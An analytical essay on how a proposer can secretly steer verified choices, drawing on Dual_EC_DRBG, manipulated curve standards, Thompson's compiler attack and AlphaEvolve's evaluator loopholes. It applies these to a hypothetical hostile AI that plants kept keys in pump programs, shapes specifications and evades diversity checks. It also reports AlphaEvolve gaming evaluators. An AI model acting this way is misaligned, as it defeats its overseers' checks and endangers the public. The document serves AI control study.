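Encryption software needs numbers that nobody can guess. It usually makes them by stretching a small random input with an algorithm. In June 2006, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard that included such an algorithm, called Dual_EC_DRBG. It relies on two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding them. Adding *s* copies of *P* gives the point *sP*. A computer can do this quickly even when *s* is enormous, but nobody knows a practical way to find *s* from *P* and *sP*.

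The algorithm keeps a secret number *s*, its state. It outputs the x-coordinate of *sQ* without the first 16 bits, and the x-coordinate of *sP* becomes the next state. In August 2007, two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, pointed out that some number *d* must satisfy *P* = *dQ*. Anyone who knows *d* can predict the output as follows:

1. Take one output and try all 65,536 values of the missing bits. One of them gives the point *sQ*.
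2. Multiply that point by *d*. The result is *sP*, because *dQ* = *P*.
3. Read off the x-coordinate of *sP*, which is the next state, and calculate all later outputs from it.

Calculating *d* from the published points is infeasible, but someone who chose *d* first could easily have calculated *Q* to match. Shumow and Ferguson substituted their own *Q*, and in every experiment 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state. They said they weren't accusing NIST of planting a back door, since they didn't know how *Q* was chosen.

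In *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*, Schneier (2007) advised people not to use the algorithm under any circumstances. NIST wrote to him that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and kept the algorithm in the standard.

### What is documented and what is inferred

Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) traced the history in *Dual EC* through emails and drafts that later became public. John Kelsey of NIST has said that the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the algorithm. In 2004 he asked Don Johnson, who had presented it at a NIST workshop, where *Q* came from. Johnson replied that *Q* was essentially the public key for some random private key. Another way of generating *Q* would have made the private key much harder to know, but Johnson wrote that the NSA had rejected this idea and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. The standard explained how users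 could generate their own points but recommended against it, and only products that used the original points could get government certification.

In September 2013, newspapers reported on classified memos that appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. By then, dozens of commercial software libraries offered the algorithm, and one from RSA Security used it by default. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make it the default. NIST removed the algorithm in a November 2014 draft and confirmed the removal in the final revision, citing public concerns.

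Whoever generated *Q* provably could have kept a key, and tests show that such a key would work. Bernstein and other researchers put their own points into widely used encryption libraries. A cluster of 16 processors took at most about two seconds to recover the state from one RSA library and at most about three hours from Microsoft's.

The NSA's own key has never become public. The memos, the reported payment and the objection to another way of generating *Q* strongly suggest that the agency kept one on purpose. A former NSA official has given a different account, in which the agency wanted the algorithm in the standard for its own use and was happy for others to choose their own points, but this doesn't explain the certification rule.

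Someone else later exploited the same weakness. In December 2015, Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in the operating system of its network security devices. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, analysed the code and found that a change to one of the algorithm's parameters made it possible to decrypt private network traffic just by listening to it.

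### Harm that depends on what the proposer knows

This case reveals a gap in the density-ratio bound. If the NSA picked a secret number at random and calculated *Q* from it, every point on the curve was equally likely, just as if an honest person had drawn a point at random without learning its key. The density ratio is 1 and the selection power is zero bits, yet the proposer can read the traffic every time. The bound assumes that harm depends only on which option is selected, but here it also depends on what the proposer knows about that option.

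An AI generator could use the same trick. Suppose each pump program contains a public key for recognising genuine maintenance commands. No verifier can distinguish a key whose private half the AI has kept from one supplied by the city's engineers. If all 100 programs contain keys whose private halves the AI has kept, picking one at random always gives the AI command of the pumps. Fischer's hashed subset wouldn't help, because the AI could keep generating keys until it had a program that qualified.

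The remedy is for a trusted party to generate every such value after the generator has submitted its program. Shumow and Ferguson similarly suggested a fresh random *Q* for each use of the algorithm. However, the specification has to identify all such values, and in a long program some may look like ordinary constants.

### A million defensible curves

Standards bodies also supply elliptic curves. In *How to manipulate curve standards*, Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015) asked how much freedom a dishonest standards body would have if it knew of a secret weakness. They assumed that the weakness affects a share ε of the curves that pass all public tests, so ε is the harmful share.

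NIST published some of its curves with a seed, a number that a hash function turns into the curve. Checking one of these "verifiably random" curves shows only that it came from its seed, and a dishonest proposer could have tried billions of seeds first. To demonstrate this, Bernstein and colleagues searched for curves with a coefficient that began with BADA55EC, a harmless pattern that occurs once in about four billion tries. Finding it takes 32 bits of selection power, and they did so within seven hours using 41 graphics cards.

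A German consortium called Brainpool had objected to unexplained seeds and derived its own from the digits of π and *e*. This seems to leave no choice, but somebody still has to decide which constant to use and how to turn it into a curve. Bernstein and colleagues wrote down variations that they thought the public would accept:

- 17 constants, such as π, √2 and the cosine of 1, and their reciprocals
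- about three ways of cutting a string of bits out of the constant
- 10 versions of a hash function
- 9 ways of adding a counter
- 6 input lengths, each in two byte orders
- 8 ways of deriving the curve's two coefficients

These choices combine to give about a million procedures, or 20 bits. The researchers had decided in advance to look for BADA55 anywhere in one coefficient. It appears there by chance about once in 130,000 tries, and quite a few of their procedures produced it. One starts from the cosine of 1, uses a current hash standard, and is simpler than Brainpool's own procedure.

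They also counted the choices under two stricter rules: taking the smallest numbers that satisfy stated criteria, and taking the fastest curve. *Failures in NISTs ECC standards* (2016) notes that if each choice gives an independent curve, the chance that at least one of *N* curves is weak is 1 − (1 − ε)^*N*. The last column applies this formula to a weakness that affects one curve in a million.

| Rule for choosing the curve | Defensible choices | Bits | Chance that a weak curve is available |
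|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest curve | under 960 | under 10 | under 0.1% |
| Smallest numbers that meet the criteria | 294,912 | 18.2 | 26% |
| Digits of a natural constant, as listed above | about 1 million | 20 | 65% |
| The same, with freedom over the prime and other criteria | over 1 billion | over 30 | almost 100% |

Bernstein and colleagues don't claim that anyone has carried out such an attack. They also don't measure what the public would accept, so the counts depend on their judgement. But the total comes from multiplying many small choices, so dropping one or two removes only a few bits. They report that people who see a single procedure typically notice only a few of the choices behind it and find it hard to believe that there could be a million.

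Picking the fastest curve is the rule with the fewest choices, although picking the most useful option was among the easiest rules to exploit when a generator wrote the whole pool. The curve rule is harder to exploit because anyone can propose a faster curve and prove its speed with a public benchmark, so a dishonest proposer has to offer a faster curve than every honest proposer. An AI faces no such competition if it is the only one that can write efficient pump programs.

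A public procedure also gives no protection unless someone runs it. When Bernstein and colleagues ran Brainpool's published procedure, it did not produce most of Brainpool's published curves. A document published a few years after the standard described a procedure that did produce them. Bernstein and colleagues found no sign that anyone had ever mentioned the mismatch.

For AI generators, the rules of selection are also options that someone proposes. An AI that helps to draft a specification might choose the units, tolerances, file format and test cases, and give a truthful reason for each choice. Twenty independent choices between two reasonable alternatives give just over a million possible specifications, and the AI can pick one whose gaps suit the programs it plans to write.

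### Fixing the procedure before the draw

The obvious fix is to settle every detail of the procedure before drawing the random input. *Trap Me If You Can* (Baignères, Delerablée and colleagues, 2015) proposed a way to do this for elliptic curves. CryptoExperts published the source code for the whole procedure, committed to it, and then took the seed from many later lottery draws. A dishonest author could still have chosen among a million procedures, but without knowing the seed he couldn't tell which would lead to a weak curve. The risk then falls back to about ε, unless the procedure favours a family of curves in which the weakness is more common.

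Lotteries can be rigged, however. In a mailing-list thread titled *Million Dollar Curve*, Bernstein (2016) cited an insider who won $14.3 million after secretly installing software on the computer that drew a lottery's numbers. Combining many lotteries makes this harder, because the rigger must control one draw and know the results of all the others. But if he controls the last draw and can choose among a million results, he regains 20 bits of control over the combined result. In the same thread, Maxwell (2016) preferred a scheme that starts with a document stating exactly how people will use the randomness, and publishes its hash so that nobody can edit it unnoticed.

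The number of redraws also needs a limit, as with Fischer's hashed subset. Organisers who could find reasons to discard the result and draw a thousand times would gain about ten bits of influence over the outcome.

### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's test

A compiler translates the source code programmers write into machine code a computer can run. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson explained how a compiler could hide a back door that nobody would find by reading source code. When the tampered compiler compiles the login program, it makes the program accept a secret password. It also adds both changes to any new compiler it builds from the compiler's own source code. The attacker can then remove the malicious code from the source, because compiling the clean source with the tampered compiler produces another tampered compiler.

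Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, showed how a second compiler can expose the tampering. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler is supposed to be the result of compiling its own source code with itself. The test then has three steps:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with an independent compiler.
2. Use the resulting compiler to compile the same source code again.
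3. Compare this second result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

The compiler from the first step will have different machine code from the suspect one, because two compilers rarely translate the same source code identically. But it should behave as the source code prescribes, so in the second step it should produce exactly the machine code that an uncorrupted copy of the suspect compiler would produce. If the suspect compiler contains anything extra, the comparison will show a mismatch. Wheeler proved this formally and tried the method on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and GCC, a large, widely used compiler.

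The second compiler only has to translate this one piece of source code correctly, even if it isn't trustworthy in general, so an attacker would have to tamper with both compilers in matching ways. Consensus sampling requires much more, because it needs honest models that often write the same thing. Wheeler's two compilers can differ greatly, because the source code and the translation rules together allow only one correct output. If they allowed more than one, the comparison could fail without any tampering, as it would if a compiler inserted the current time into its output.

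A planning problem doesn't have a single correct answer, so if two honest AIs write different pump programs, even in a canonical form, the difference is not evidence against either. The city could instead ask for the schedule that uses the least electricity, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. A second solver could then expose any deviation, and the AI would have no choice left to abuse. But the city would again be taking the top-ranked option every time, and that may be the schedule that never flushes the pipes.

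The test also doesn't examine the source code. If an AI writes a compiler with a back door in its source code, both routes produce the same machine code and the comparison succeeds. For the city, Wheeler's method could help show that the program controlling the pumps is the one the verifier checked, but it wouldn't detect the dependence on the outside forecasting service.

### AlphaEvolve and its evaluators

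AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, already pairs an AI generator with an automatic check. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a user supplies instructions, a first version of a program and an evaluator, which is code that scores programs. Language models propose changes, the evaluator scores each new version, and only the top-ranked correct programs return to the database from which the next round starts. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) lists applications including scheduling work in data centres, simplifying circuits for AI chips and making language model training more efficient.

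AlphaEvolve also sometimes exploits loopholes in its evaluators instead of solving the problem, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applied it to a large collection of mathematical problems. One kind arose when the evaluator checked a condition only at selected points, although it had to hold everywhere. For example, if a curve must never fall below zero but the evaluator checks only 1,000 points on it, a program can score well with a curve that dips below zero between them.

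Later users describe the same difficulty. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) says that AlphaEvolve optimises whatever the evaluator measures. The most time-consuming part of that project was revising the set-up until it matched the intended mathematical goal. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that users often began with a clear objective but spent many months discovering constraints they had failed to state. These users were experts working on mathematical problems, where people can usually say precisely what they want, and it is much harder to state what a city wants from its water supply.

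Repeated selection can cause all of this without a hostile generator, because the effects of each round multiply. If each round keeps the top tenth of a large population of programs, selection can make one kind of program up to ten times as common per round, and up to 10,000 times as common (13.3 bits) after four rounds. Programs that exploit a loophole could therefore grow from one in 10,000 to the whole population in four rounds if they score best.

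To keep its population varied, AlphaEvolve can preserve programs that differ in features such as length and complexity, even when they don't have the top score. This helps the search, but a hostile model could write short, long, simple and complex programs that all contain the same dependence. The proposals also come from one company's models, the Gemini family, so even varied programs come from related sources.

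Unlike the city, the mathematicians could recognise a false solution by looking at it, correct the evaluator and run the search again. A loophole that raises the score attracts attention because the result looks too good. A hostile generator could choose a harmful program with an ordinary score, which would give nobody a reason to inspect it.

### Code from a single source

The more code one model writes, the closer its developer comes to having a single generator for all its code. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This self-reported figure doesn't measure how much choice the model had, since people may have closely specified or revised much of that code. But if a model that wrote 80% of a pool were hostile, the other contributors would dilute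 its influence by only about 0.3 bits.

Thompson's argument applies more loosely to a model that writes the software for training and testing its successor, much like a compiler that compiles the next compiler. Nobody can run Wheeler's test on such a model, because no source code determines what the successor should be. A developer could ask another company's model to write the same training software, but the two versions would differ even without tampering, and so would the models they produced.

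There appears to be no public evidence that any deployed AI has deliberately filled a pool of verified options with ones that served its own aims. The known cases involve people with motives or searches without any. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because such shaping would be hard to detect. Experts suspected a backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG in 2007, but the strongest evidence of intent came from memos leaked six years later, and inspecting the constant *Q* could not have provided it. An AI might leave no memos, but its developers can run it thousands of times on the same task and study how its choices are distributed, which was not possible with the NSA.
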